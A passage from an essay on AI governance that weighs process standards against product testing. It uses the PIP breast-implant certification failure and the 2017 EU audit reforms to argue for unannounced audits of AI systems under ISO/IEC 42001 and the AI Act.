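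Process standards also remain useful as technology changes. A limit written for one type of camera may be useless once suppliers change the technology, but a requirement to repeat the risk assessment when something significant changes applied to image classifiers in 2023 and applies to purchasing agents now. Because product standards take years and models change within months, this is a strong argument for having process standards, though it doesn't show that they are enough.

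Critics usually say that these standards reward paperwork. An auditor with three days can check whether a test report exists much faster than whether the test was good, and companies learn to produce what auditors look at. For an engineer with ten days before the audit, the rational choice is to spend eight on missing documents and two on braking trials, even though the pickers would benefit more from the trials.

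The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while holding a European certificate for its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. In that time it never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. The court held that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to do these things unless there were signs that something was wrong.

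PIP was committing fraud, and most companies with a weak reward function are not, but in both cases an auditor can review a quality system for ten years without testing what it produces. EU lawmakers responded to PIP by changing the audit for medical devices. The 2017 regulation requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The AI Act has a similar rule for the few systems that go to a notified body, which must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. A certifier of ISO/IEC 42001 has no such duty under the management standard, but a customer's contract could require the auditor to arrive without notice, choose a blocked aisle and a busy hour, and watch what the planner does.
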